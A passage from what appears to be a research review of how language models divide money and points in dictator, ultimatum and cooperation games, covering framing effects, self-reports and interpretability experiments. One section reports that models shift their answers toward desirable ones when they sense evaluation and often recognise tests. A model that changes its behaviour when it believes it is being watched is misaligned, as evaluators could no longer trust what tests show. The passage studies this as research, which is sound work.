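where s is the player's own payoff and o is the other person's. The weight α is 1 for a purely selfish player and 0.5 for one who counts both people equally. A higher ρ means more willingness to accept inequality for the sake of a larger total, and ρ near zero gives the Cobb-Douglas case.

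| What the points bought | GPT-3.5: α | GPT-3.5: ρ | People: α | People: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for oneself or another person | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| The better or worse outcome of a gamble | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |

In the table, GPT-3.5 weighed itself against a stranger in almost exactly the way it weighed meat against tomatoes. People's numbers vary a lot from row to row, as we'd expect if they were thinking about what the points were for. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as more other-regarding than people, but the table suggests that the model used much the same weighting whatever the points were for.

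Dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates would produce the model's numbers, because that is the best choice when α and ρ are both 0.5. If a point yields four units for the stranger and one for the player, the player gives 80 points and keeps 20. A model could follow this simple rule without using the fact that one of the "goods" is a person's income.

The next experiment supports this reading. Chen and colleagues rewrote the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" without changing the options. GPT-3.5's score in the social task fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and it no longer gave more when giving was cheaper. The rewording also made people less consistent, but by a smaller amount. When the model had to pick from a list of 11 divisions instead of naming its own, its score was 0.871 and it chose the extremes much more often.

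Chen and colleagues suggest that "50-50 split" is a common phrase in texts about dividing things, and that the model falls back on the midpoint when a task looks unfamiliar. Halving alone can't explain the score of 0.698, though, because a player who always halves her points behaves like a Cobb-Douglas altruist and scores a perfect 1.

These results, together with Dodivers and Rafai's finding that GPT-3.5 gives half regardless of the multiplier, most likely mean that the model had several procedures for dividing things, and the layout of the numbers determined which one it used. Newer models handle arithmetic far better. The comparison with meat and tomatoes would be worth repeating on all of these, since better arithmetic alone would raise their consistency scores.

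### The same game from three positions

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve and Stanford, tested the broadest set of wording changes. It covered ten openly available models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the research institute AllenAI.

The first test was a control called the pie game, in which Player A divides a pot into two accounts and Player B chooses which one to take. B will take the larger account, so an even division is best for a selfish Player A as well as a fair one. All eight models tested on this game divided the pot roughly in half. This is little evidence of generosity, but it shows that the models could handle a simple division problem.

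In their version of the dictator game, Player A offers B a share of the pot. B can refuse, but then A keeps everything, so refusing hurts only B. Cook and colleagues presented the game from three positions. The model either advised Player A, played as Player A, or divided the pot with the user, who wrote "You will choose a proportion of the pot (p) to offer to me." Their regressions give these approximate offers when the model did not have to state a reason:

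| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
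| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mistral Small 3.1 went from offering 1% to offering 44% although the recipient's payoffs were the same. This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that the model's offers depend on what happens to the recipient, because the adviser prompt changes more than the point of view. It also reminds the model that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, and a model that cared about Player B might still follow that instruction when advising someone else. A fair comparison would either drop the reminder or include it in all three versions.

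The other two columns don't have this problem, and they help test the assistant-habit explanation. If a model shares because training rewarded it for pleasing users, it should be most generous when the user is the recipient. Llama 4 Maverick fits this prediction, since it offered the user 20% and Player B almost nothing. But both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered an anonymous Player B. The labels "Player A" and "Player B" may have been a stronger cue to share, because they appear throughout the literature on bargaining games.

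Cook and colleagues also varied the character the models played. They gave seven models 60 detailed personas and collected about 25,000 replies from each model. The choice of persona explained roughly two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% in any other model's. Most models kept offering about the same share and described it in the persona's terms. For example, a model playing an accountant called Kathleen presented a 45% offer as a practical compromise in keeping with her professional values.

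This is a problem for a simple version of the simulated-character explanation. But a language model wrote the personas' descriptions, and at least some are very flattering. One persona from the same collection is Kayla, a secretary who brings warmth to every room. If most of the characters are nice, they may all give about half.

### When a model recognises the game

These offers are harder to interpret because Player B can refuse them. Unlike in the ultimatum game, a refusal here can only benefit Player A. Yet Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that offers of about 40% to 50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3's explanation for offering almost nothing was "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing."

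Both replies imply that Player A needs the offer to be accepted. If the models were reasoning about the ultimatum game, Phi 4's offer was partly protection against a threat that didn't exist, and we can't count it as a gift. The standard dictator game avoids this confusion because the recipient has nothing to decide.

The replies also show that two models can recognise the same family of games and respond differently. In economic theory, the best offer is the smallest possible one, but people in experiments offer a good deal more. Gemma 3 followed the theory, while Phi 4 followed the experimental results. So even if a model is recalling the literature, we can't predict how much it will give unless we know which part it will draw on.

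DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, used both game theory and claims about how people behave in a single answer. In an ultimatum game run by Polachek and colleagues, it began with the theoretical minimum offer of one rupee, then recalled from "studies" that people reject low offers, and then considered the 30% to 40% that it believed proposers usually choose.

Models can also recognize tasks other than sharing games. Cook and colleagues gave their models a job-search problem that the economist John McCall published in 1970, and many identified it immediately. Researchers who want to study a model's own preferences therefore have good reason to disguise the task.

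### From equal offers to a dislike of inequality

Before disguising the dictator game, Cook and colleagues used the undisguised offers to estimate how much each model dislikes inequality. They adapted a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If Player A offers a share p of the pot, the offer is worth

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share A keeps. The second, which Cook and colleagues call greed aversion, is a penalty for having more than B. The third is a penalty for having less than B.

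As long as A is ahead, raising the offer by one percentage point reduces her share by one point but narrows the gap by two. This is worthwhile only if 2α is greater than 1, meaning α is above ½. In that case, she does best to keep raising the offer until the split is even, since going further would reduce her share and put her behind. If α is below ½, even the first step isn't worthwhile. Under the formula, the best offer is therefore either half or nothing. With α at 0.6, offering nothing is worth 0.40 to her, offering 30% is worth 0.46 and offering half is worth 0.50. With α at 0.4, the same offers are worth 0.60, 0.54 and 0.50.

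Real offers are more scattered than this, so Cook and colleagues added random noise and found the values that made the observed offers most likely. They estimated greed aversion at about 1.5 for Phi 4, 1.8 for Mistral v0.3 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, but only 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. They could not estimate it for Gemma 3 because that model always offered zero. For people, they cite averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two penalties. Economists usually assign the letters α and β the other way round, but the comparison comes out the same because both averages are below ½.

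The estimates don't fully support Cook and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models have consistent preferences and dislike inequality more than people do. The formula turns any habit of offering half into a high value of α, whatever the reason for the habit. Cook and colleagues also treat offers that did not depend on the size of the pot as a sign of consistency, but someone who always says "half" would pass that test too.

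Applying a multiplier to the amount sent would test the formula. With α at 1.8, a player should send $80 of her $100 when the recipient gets only a quarter of what she sends, and $20 when the recipient gets four times what she sends. If Mistral v0.3 did that, the result would support the claim that it dislikes inequality. If it sent $50 both times, the estimate of 1.8 would reflect a focal point instead, as Dodivers and Rafai found for GPT-3.5.

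### The dictator game in disguise

Cook and colleagues disguised the game by keeping its payoffs and replacing its story, a technique they call prompt masking. In the foreign-exchange version, a trader holds euros worth $201,000 and can offer them to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $201,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market price and receives the full $201,000. The discount corresponds to the gift in the original game, so a trader who wants to make the most money should set it at zero.

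Both Llama 4 models stopped giving in this version. OLMo 2, which offered around half in all three positions of the ordinary game, set a discount of well under 10%. Gemma 3 again offered nothing.

Other disguised versions of the game still involved another person. In one, the user has come home from Japan with yen and can sell them at a discount to a best friend or an acquaintance who is moving there. In another, a landlord can offer a tenant a rent reduction. The table compares these with the adviser version of the ordinary game, because in each the model is helping someone else decide. The figures are only rough guides, because they are baseline estimates from small samples and aren't adjusted for the size of the pot.

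| Model | Ordinary game, as adviser | Yen for an acquaintance | Landlord and tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% |

One reading is that the models follow a norm cued by the story. "Players" dividing a "pot" suggest splitting evenly, and currency traders suggest selling at the market price. If the models had been responding to the payoffs, the story shouldn't have mattered, because the payoffs did not change.

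The landlord version is the best evidence for this reading. Gemma 3, which gave nothing in any position of the ordinary game, reduced the rent by 13%. If the new wording had only hidden the sharing norm, it could not have made a selfish player generous. Each story seems instead to have its own customary amount to give: half of a pot, a modest reduction in rent and nothing in foreign exchange.

The other reading is that the foreign-exchange version removes the information that a person stands to gain. The buyer is an institution, and even a kind person would have little reason to give it $100,000. A trader who did so with an employer's money would probably lose his job. On this reading, the models stopped giving for the same reason a considerate person would, and the result isn't evidence against their having a concern for others. Cook and colleagues did not run the disguised versions on people,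 so we don't know how many human dictators would also have stopped giving.

If the second reading were right, putting a person back into the story should restore the giving. In the yen version, it did so for Phi 4, which offered 53%, and partly for OLMo 2. Offers from Phi 4's two reasoning variants and both Llama models again fell to zero. Offers were also almost the same whether the buyer was the user's best friend or an acquaintance. Most people would give a best friend a better price, so the offers don't seem to reflect much consideration of the buyer.

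Even so, the yen version isn't decisive. The user asking for advice is the seller, and a helpful assistant might protect their money at the buyer's expense. The buyer also doesn't seem to need a discount.

I lean towards the cued norm as the explanation for most of these models, mainly because of the landlord result and the models' indifference to friendship. The foreign-exchange result is the most dramatic but deserves the least weight, because Cook and colleagues found their disguises through a lot of trial and error, looking for ones that moved the models towards maximizing their payoffs. They also shifted offers by intervening on the models' internal activity, which is a separate kind of evidence.

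### Are there stable preferences to find?

A broader objection is that all of this work assumes models have preferences, when their answers may depend mainly on how the question is presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise this objection about cultural values. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Then they reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with a number instead of the full text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

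They also re-examined a finding by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The main results did not hold up when models could answer that they were indifferent.

The point about indifference also applies to the dictator game, although the study isn't about money. A dictator has to name an amount and can't answer "I don't mind". Half is a natural answer when the outcome doesn't matter to the one choosing. Researchers could let a model answer that it has no preference, then see how many even splits remain. If a model still chose half, that would at least show that it prefers half to leaving the amount open.

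Results in sharing games are similarly unstable. In a second version of their ultimatum prompt, Polachek and colleagues repeated near the end the instruction to respond as if human, and seven of the ten models offered more, although the repetition added no information about the responder or the money. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that inducing sadness made reasoning models give more in the dictator game, with weaker and less regular effects on other models. This fits a model that portrays a sad person, because a change of mood does not change the recipient's payoff.

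Models seem to do worse on harder tasks. In a job-search problem, Cook and colleagues had models decide each day whether to accept a permanent wage or wait for a better one while collecting unemployment benefit. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted wages below the benefit, and Mistral v0.3 accepted almost any wage. The researchers' estimates of patience varied widely, even for the same model and story.

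Sensitivity to wording can't by itself disprove a preference, because people's choices also depend on wording. In Krupka and Weber's experiment, people divided $10 differently when they could take money as well as give it, though the possible outcomes were the same. A change in giving counts against an other-regarding disposition only when nothing has changed that would matter to someone who cared about the recipient. If a model gives a different amount when "1 point = 4 units" is rewritten as "¼ point = 1 unit", that is clear evidence against such a disposition, but a different amount when a bank replaces a stranger is not.

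*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a model's behaviour carries over when a task is described differently. It covers four models and seven tasks, including the dictator game. The method fits a predictor to a model's choices under several descriptions of a task, then tests it on a new description. A second predictor, fitted to choices made under the new description, provides a benchmark for how well any prediction could do. The closer the first predictor's performance is to the second's, the more the behaviour carries over. The test is more informative when the descriptions vary widely, because a habit of saying "half" would carry over perfectly between descriptions that all look like sharing.

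### A disguise that keeps the person

A better test would make clear that the model's choice affects another person, without looking like a sharing game. Suppose the model manages a scanner in a records office, and the scanner will shut down for maintenance in 94 minutes. The scanner first works through the model's own backlog, which the model would otherwise have to clear the next day. It then switches to forms that a clerk, Dalia, would otherwise have to type in by hand before going home. The researcher asks the model only at which minute the scanner should switch.

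The task has the structure of a dictator game, with minutes instead of dollars. It avoids words such as "share", "player", "offer" and "fair", and the halfway point is minute 47, an unremarkable number. Dalia can't refuse, the model isn't advising anyone, and nobody has told it to maximize its own total.

The multiplier becomes the time that Dalia saves for each minute of scanning. It could be four minutes, one minute or a quarter of a minute. For a multiplier of zero, the researcher could mention that Dalia always takes the last bus, at 9:40, and will have finished typing well before then, so scanning her forms would not get her home any sooner. Since she might still enjoy the rest, the researcher could instead say that a colleague has already typed in the forms.

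The effect of the disguise could be measured by comparing it with familiar wording, in which "Player A" divides 94 minutes with "Player B". Each wording should also be tested with a case where sharing benefits nobody, such as one where the second account belongs to a discontinued program that deletes whatever it receives.

| | A person benefits | Nobody benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sharing words | Cued norm: gives. Other-regarding disposition: gives | Cued norm: gives. Other-regarding disposition: gives nothing |
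| Scanner task | Cued norm: gives nothing. Other-regarding disposition: gives | Both give nothing |

The design has weaknesses. Mentioning that a clerk wants to go home may cue kindness, so the change from a multiplier of one to a multiplier of zero is more informative than the amount of time she gets. A model playing a kind and attentive character would also help Dalia, and this test can't distinguish that from a disposition to help. And a backlog may burden a model no more than losing imaginary dollars does, in which case the model might give her all 94 minutes without sacrificing anything.

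The researcher should also run the task on people, and check in separate conversations that the model can work out when Dalia will leave under each changeover. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake an arithmetic error for indifference.

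## What models say about sharing and what they do

Giving a language model a questionnaire about its own altruism takes far less work than building a task that disguises what it tests. A model can answer the questions and explain its choices fluently, but its answers come from the same training as its sharing behavior, and the training text includes many people describing themselves as kind. These self-reports are useful evidence only if they help predict what the model will do.

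### Three measures of altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared words with choices in 24 models from nine providers. One measure was a word-association test. The models sorted words such as "generous", "caring", "greedy" and "cruel" under either "Self-interest" or "Other-interest". The score was

P(positive word → other-interest) + P(negative word → self-interest) − 1,

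which runs from −1 to 1. A model that puts 95% of the positive words under other-interest and 92% of the negative words under self-interest scores 0.87, which was also the average across the models.

Andric adapted this from a test that times how quickly people pair words, which is meant to detect attitudes they wouldn't admit to. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so Andric counted how they sorted the words. That makes it mostly a vocabulary test. "Generous" means willing to give to others, so even a thoroughly selfish model that knew English would score close to 1. Also, 42% of the models scored above 0.9, which leaves little variation that could predict anything else.

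Andric measured behaviour by giving the models 17 scenarios with two options each, one favouring oneself and one favouring somebody else. In one, the models chose whether a friend should keep $100 or donate all of it. Other choices were between spending a free Saturday relaxing and helping a neighbour move, and between waiting for help when a stranger is drowning and swimming out. On average, the models picked the option favouring others 65.6% of the time, ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

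The scenarios had no middle option because every model chose "Balanced" every time in a pilot study that offered one. That answer is another even split, and it hid large differences between models that appeared when the middle option was removed.

Andric hoped to get less guarded answers by prompting the model to advise a friend, so any loss or risk from these choices would fall on the friend and not the model. A considerate adviser might well tell a friend not to donate everything, or not to swim out to a drowning stranger, because untrained rescuers can drown too, but the scoring counts this concern for the friend as selfishness.

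The remaining measure was a questionnaire of 15 statements about altruism, which the models rated from 1 to 7. The average was 5.65, which Andric converted to a percentage as (5.65 − 1) / 6, or 77.5%. The models' average score for behaviour was lower, at 65.6%. Eighteen of the 24 rated themselves more than five percentage points above their behaviour. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% but scored 56% for behaviour, while GPT-4o's figures were 73% and 71%. Andric suggests that training may reward models for expressing kind values but not for acting on them.

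The size of the gap doesn't mean much, because one number is a position on a rating scale and the other is a share of choices in 17 scenarios. Replacing the scenario about a drowning stranger with one about a tourist who needs directions would raise the second number and shrink the gap, even if the models stayed the same.

Comparing models with each other avoids this problem. If self-reports are informative, the models that claim the most altruism should also make altruistic choices most often. The correlation between claimed altruism and behaviour was 0.36 (p = 0.08). The correlation between word associations and behaviour was 0.22 (p = 0.29), so the associations did not predict behaviour in this sample. But with only 24 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.57, which does not rule out a moderate relationship. In an earlier pilot with eight models, this correlation was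 −0.63.

Researchers could get a better self-report by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which option it would choose in each scenario. Andric recommends matching questions to behaviour in this way. Researchers could also have each model predict the other models' choices. If a model predicts its own choices no better than theirs, its self-report probably reflects general knowledge of how assistants behave.

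### Looking good to whoever is asking

People tend to describe themselves in ways that others will approve of, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes standard scales for detecting it. The scales include statements that few people could truthfully make, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake".

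Models show social desirability bias too. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) gave models personality surveys and varied how many questions they saw, which affected how easily they could infer that they were being evaluated. GPT-4's answers shifted towards the desirable end by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 would move an average person past about 88% of the population.

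In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models invented personas with known personalities to check whether a questionnaire recovered the right traits. Ordinary rating scales produced a large bias toward socially desirable answers. They then had the models choose which of two statements fitted better, pairing statements about different traits that sounded equally desirable. This greatly reduced the bias and still recovered the personas fairly well. In a version for altruism, a model might choose between "I share what I have" and "I keep my promises". Andric's scenarios also force a choice, but one option usually sounds kinder than the other.

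All of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and a model that thinks someone is judging it could give more or less than it otherwise would. It might give more if it takes the dictator game for a test of kindness, and less if it takes the game for an economics exam. Newer models are often good at recognising tests, so researchers can't assume that a model gives in an experiment what it would give elsewhere. Some researchers even tell the model that it is in a study. Li and Shirado's system prompt begins "You are participating in a study."

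A researcher could tell a model in some conversations that a reader will score its answer for generosity, tell it in others that the reader will score it for strategic skill, and not mention scoring in the rest. If the model's gifts match what the reader is scoring while the recipient's payoff stays the same, that would favour the assistant-habit explanation. But telling the model how it will be scored also hints at what to do. A more informative test would compare the ordinary game with the same division made as part of a routine job, like the scanner task, where nothing suggests that anyone is assessing generosity.

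### Giving less after reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado, at Carnegie Mellon University, compared four of them with counterparts that answer directly, running each model 100 times per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up 100 points so that the other receives 200. In their public goods game, a player who contributes loses 50 points overall, and each of the other three players gains 50.

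| Model, without → with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

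GPT-4o split the points evenly in 99% of its dictator games, whereas o1 gave nothing in 16% of them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

Models such as GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason. Its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps before answering. Having it reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by about 58%.

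Those prompts may have influenced the model's answer as well as giving it time to think. In one trial, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which largely determines the answer. Telling a model to reconsider can also suggest that its first answer was wrong. Starting some trials with a first answer that keeps the points would show whether reflection makes the model more selfish or just makes it change its answer.

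### Why reasoning might reduce giving

The drop could mean that the sharing norm is shallow and gives way to calculation. Li and Shirado compare this to a finding that people who decide faster are more cooperative. They suggest that post-training taught models to cooperate, while reasoning methods carried over a competitive approach from programs built to beat people at games such as poker. This suggestion is speculative and doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating almost every time in two of the three games.

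As dictators, all four reasoning models gave between 28% and 42% on average, although game theory recommends giving nothing. This counts against another possible explanation, that reasoning helps a model recall the theory. DeepSeek-R1's gifts averaged 27.6%, almost exactly the human average, but with a standard deviation of only about four points they varied far less than people's do. R1 may have been recalling the published average rather than the theory. As a responder in the ultimatum game, its minimum acceptable offer averaged 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for V3, whereas a player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. But R1 did follow the theory in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where it never cooperated. So if it was recalling the literature, it drew on different parts of it for different games.

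Reasoning could also change how a model interprets the task. Li and Shirado's prompts call each situation a game and count points, but they don't give the player a goal. A model that works through the options may conclude that it should score as highly as possible. *Sparks of Rationality* found something like this with gambles, where reasoning models maximised their expected winnings without being given a goal. In the dictator game, though, the highest-scoring answer is so obvious that the question makes more sense as one about sharing. This would explain why giving fell much less than cooperation did in the other games, at least for the OpenAI and Google models.

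Different readings of the game seem the most plausible explanation for those two companies' models, and this is easy to test. Researchers could tell the models in the prompt that nobody is keeping score and the points don't count towards anything. If o1 then gave as much as GPT-4o, its lower gifts without that prompt would be evidence of how it interprets the game, but little evidence of how much it cares about the other player.

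Results from newer models are also evidence against the idea that reasoning simply makes models selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which all reason, cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. Three older models without explicit reasoning cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time. Cooperating can raise a player's own score over repeated rounds, so these results don't contradict Li and Shirado's results from single rounds.

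The researchers added a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner, while the reasoning models always cooperated. If a model turns down an option that is better for both players, we should hesitate to read its cooperation elsewhere as concern for the other player. Reasoning seems to make choices depend more on the payoffs, which is necessary for acting out of concern for others but also for acting selfishly.

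The last round of the prisoner's dilemma comes closest to giving in the dictator game. If the partner cooperates, a player who also cooperates gets 5 points, as does the partner. A player who defects gets 7 and leaves the partner with 2. Cooperating therefore means giving up 2 points so that the partner gets 3 more, with no later round to earn them back. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. Claude may have been following a norm of returning favours, since the models generally defected against exploitative partners. All three models reason, so reasoning alone can't explain why one gave up the points and another didn't.

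### Sadness

In *Sparks of Rationality*, sadness made reasoning models give more. Sadness also leads people to make fairer splits. The researchers induced it in the models either by describing a sad persona or situation in the prompt, or by leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a steering vector for sadness to the model's internal activity. Both methods worked on the reasoning models.

The two methods produced different kinds of written reasoning. After a sad prompt, the model's reasoning was calm and used the emotion as a premise, along the lines of "because I feel X, I choose Y". This is close to an open description of playing a character. With the steering vector, the reasoning took on an emotional tone. That is harder to dismiss as following an instruction, but the vector may still push the model towards writing as a sad person would.

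Recall of published research linking sadness to generosity in people could explain part of the effect. The paper suggests this for the ultimatum game, where emotions had especially regular effects. However, angry people allocate less to welfare recipients than people in a neutral mood do, while inducing anger often made models recommend giving them more. Perhaps any strong emotion makes these models more generous, in which case their resemblance to sad people is partly a coincidence. Repeating the dictator game with anger would help test this.

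### Do stated reasons drive the choice?

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) studied the reasons eight models gave in dictator games with two fixed options. In one game, the model could take 800 points and leave the other player 400, or take 600 and leave the other player 800. The models reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, which was not among the eight, labelled each sentence with any value it expressed, such as self-interest, fairness or social welfare.

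A program then predicted each choice from the labels and the payoffs. It was right 97.8% of the time for GPT-4 and 82.5% to 95.8% of the time for the other models. The payoffs alone might predict many of the choices, so these figures may overstate how informative the reasons are.

Comparing different answers to the same prompt removes that problem. In both GPT models, mentioning social welfare raised the chance of choosing the option that was better for the other player by about 30 percentage points, while mentioning self-interest lowered it by 15 to 25 points. Leng and Yuan treat the effect as causal because, with the prompt fixed, the answers differ only because tokens are sampled at random. That is reasonable up to a point, since the model's reasoning is part of the text it bases its final choice on. But a sentence labelled "social welfare" may already state the choice, and then we can't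 tell whether the reason led to the choice or justified it.

Even when a stated reason drives a model's choice, it may not reflect a lasting motive. When Leng and Yuan ran the same prompt 200 times on GPT-4, some answers appealed to self-interest and others to social welfare, and the choices tended to match the reasons given. The chatbot in the game of twenty questions similarly had not settled on an object until it named one. To find a disposition, researchers would have to measure how often each reason appears across many runs and whether that frequency changes with what the recipient stands to gain.

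Leng and Yuan also tested the models without the instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning seemed to make GPT-4 and Mixtral more generous but Llama 3 70B more self-interested, so the drop that Li and Shirado found is not a general effect of reasoning.

The amount of justification a model gives is also a poor guide to how it chose a split. Einwiller and colleagues counted words such as "because" and "therefore" in the models' answers. DeepSeek-V3 used more of them when it split the money evenly than when it favoured one side, while most of the other models offered little justification for any split. An even split is easy to justify, and a model can add the justification after choosing the split some other way.

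Editing the reasoning would be a more direct test. A researcher could stop a model just before it names an option, change "the other player would get 800" to "the other player would get 400", and let it continue. If the choice changes, the model is using what it wrote about the recipient. The test wouldn't explain why the model mentioned the recipient. A model's choices can also diverge from its stated reasons when researchers intervene on its internal activity.

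## Looking inside the model while it decides

The same computation produces a model's choice and its stated reasons. When a model is openly available, researchers can inspect that computation during a sharing game and change it partway through. If changing one part changes the gift while the prompt stays the same, that part affects giving. It is harder to tell what the part represents. It might be the recipient's payoff, the idea of half, or the kind of person who splits things evenly.

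### Layers and features

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that gave away an average of $46.40, passes each prompt through 32 layers, a process Ma (2026) describes in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, and these lists are its internal activity. Each layer calculates something from the lists and adds the result to them, so later layers can still use most of the earlier information. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate the probabilities for the next token.

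A single number in a list rarely has a meaning of its own, because models represent more concepts than they have numbers and spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that helps to untangle the concepts. It approximates a list, h, as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, also a list of 4,096 numbers, and each a is the strength of that direction in h. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as sadness or equal division. Zhang and colleagues used a dictionary of 262,144 features for each layer, 64 for each of the 4,096 numbers, or about 8.4 million features in the whole model.

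### One word of difference

To find the features that matter for giving, Zhang and colleagues compared a prompt that opens with "You are a generous decision maker" with the same prompt using "selfish" instead of "generous". The model gave an average of $49.10 with "generous" and $22.10 with "selfish". With neither word it gave $46.40, so about nine-tenths of the $27 difference comes from "selfish". The comparison is therefore mostly between the model's ordinary behaviour and a selfish version of it.

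At the last token of the prompt, the researchers subtracted each layer's activity under "selfish" from its activity under "generous". They scored each feature by how far this difference pointed in the feature's direction. They repeated the comparison with eight variations, which used pots of $20, $70 and $128, words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", and "allocate" in place of "divide". They considered only features that scored among the top 1,000 in their layer for every pair of prompts and always pointed the same way. From these they kept the 2,048 with the highest average scores, about one in 4,000 of all the features. Most are in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

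A technique called the logit lens shows which tokens each of these features makes more likely, which gives a clue to what the feature means. A feature in layer 23 most strongly promotes "split", "50" and "Split", and one in layer 28 promotes "zero", "0" and "Zero". Others promote words for feelings, such as "sadness" or "fun".

Zhang and colleagues also ran the model on six sets of unrelated questions. Three sets need only quick associations, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and the other three need several steps of reasoning, such as school arithmetic. The researchers classified 327 features as mainly active on the quick questions (System 1) and 328 as mainly active on the multi-step ones (System 2), borrowing the names from a theory of fast and slow thinking in people.

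Most of the features that promote words like "half", "equal" and "split" were in the multi-step group. The April 2026 version of the study suggests that fairness may therefore depend on something like deliberation rather than being the model's automatic response. A more mundane explanation is that arithmetic problems are full of halves and equal shares. For example, one of the study's sample questions is about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. A feature for halving a quantity would be active both there and in the dictator game, even without any deliberation about fairness.

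### Swapping activity between prompts

Activation patching tests whether the features affect how much the model gives. The researchers run the model on both prompts and record the strength of each feature. They then run the "generous" prompt again, but replace the strengths of some features with those recorded under "selfish" and change nothing else. If the gift falls, those features carry part of the word's effect.

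| Features given their "selfish" strengths | Number of features | Fall in the average gift |
|---|---|---|
| All the candidates | 2,048 | 18.6 points |
| Both classified groups | 655 | 18.8 points |
| Multi-step group only | 328 | 10.3 points |
| Quick-association group only | 327 | 1.0 point |
| Random unclassified candidates | 327 | about half a point |

Patching all the candidates removes about two-thirds of the 27-point difference between the prompts, so the rest of the word's effect must come through other parts of the model. The groups don't act independently, since patching them separately lowers the gift by a total of 11.3 points, while patching them together lowers it by 18.8. The quick-association features, which tend to be in earlier layers, seem to matter mainly when the features in later layers change too. Patching in the other direction, from "generous" into "selfish", gave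 similar results.

When Zhang and colleagues sorted the features by meaning, they found that patching those that promote strategy words such as "half" and "zero" changed the gift a lot, while patching those that promote words for feelings had almost no effect. They also found more features for negative feelings than for positive ones, and suggest that the model may share more to avoid something like guilt than to seek satisfaction. Their patching results give this idea little support, since the features for feelings barely affected the gift.

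The selection procedure makes it less likely that the important features only encode the answer, "50" or "0". Half of the $20, $70 and $128 pots is $10, $35 and $64, so a feature tied only to the number 50 would probably have dropped out, though a feature for "half" would have passed.

### Adding a scaled vector

Patching explains how the model responds to "generous" and "selfish", but the ordinary prompt contains neither word. Steering can change the model's activity there too. For each of the 655 classified features, Zhang and colleagues took the difference between its strengths under the two prompts and multiplied the feature's direction by that difference. Adding up the results within each layer gave a steering vector, f. While the model reads the ordinary prompt, they replace its activity h with

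h′ = h + αf,

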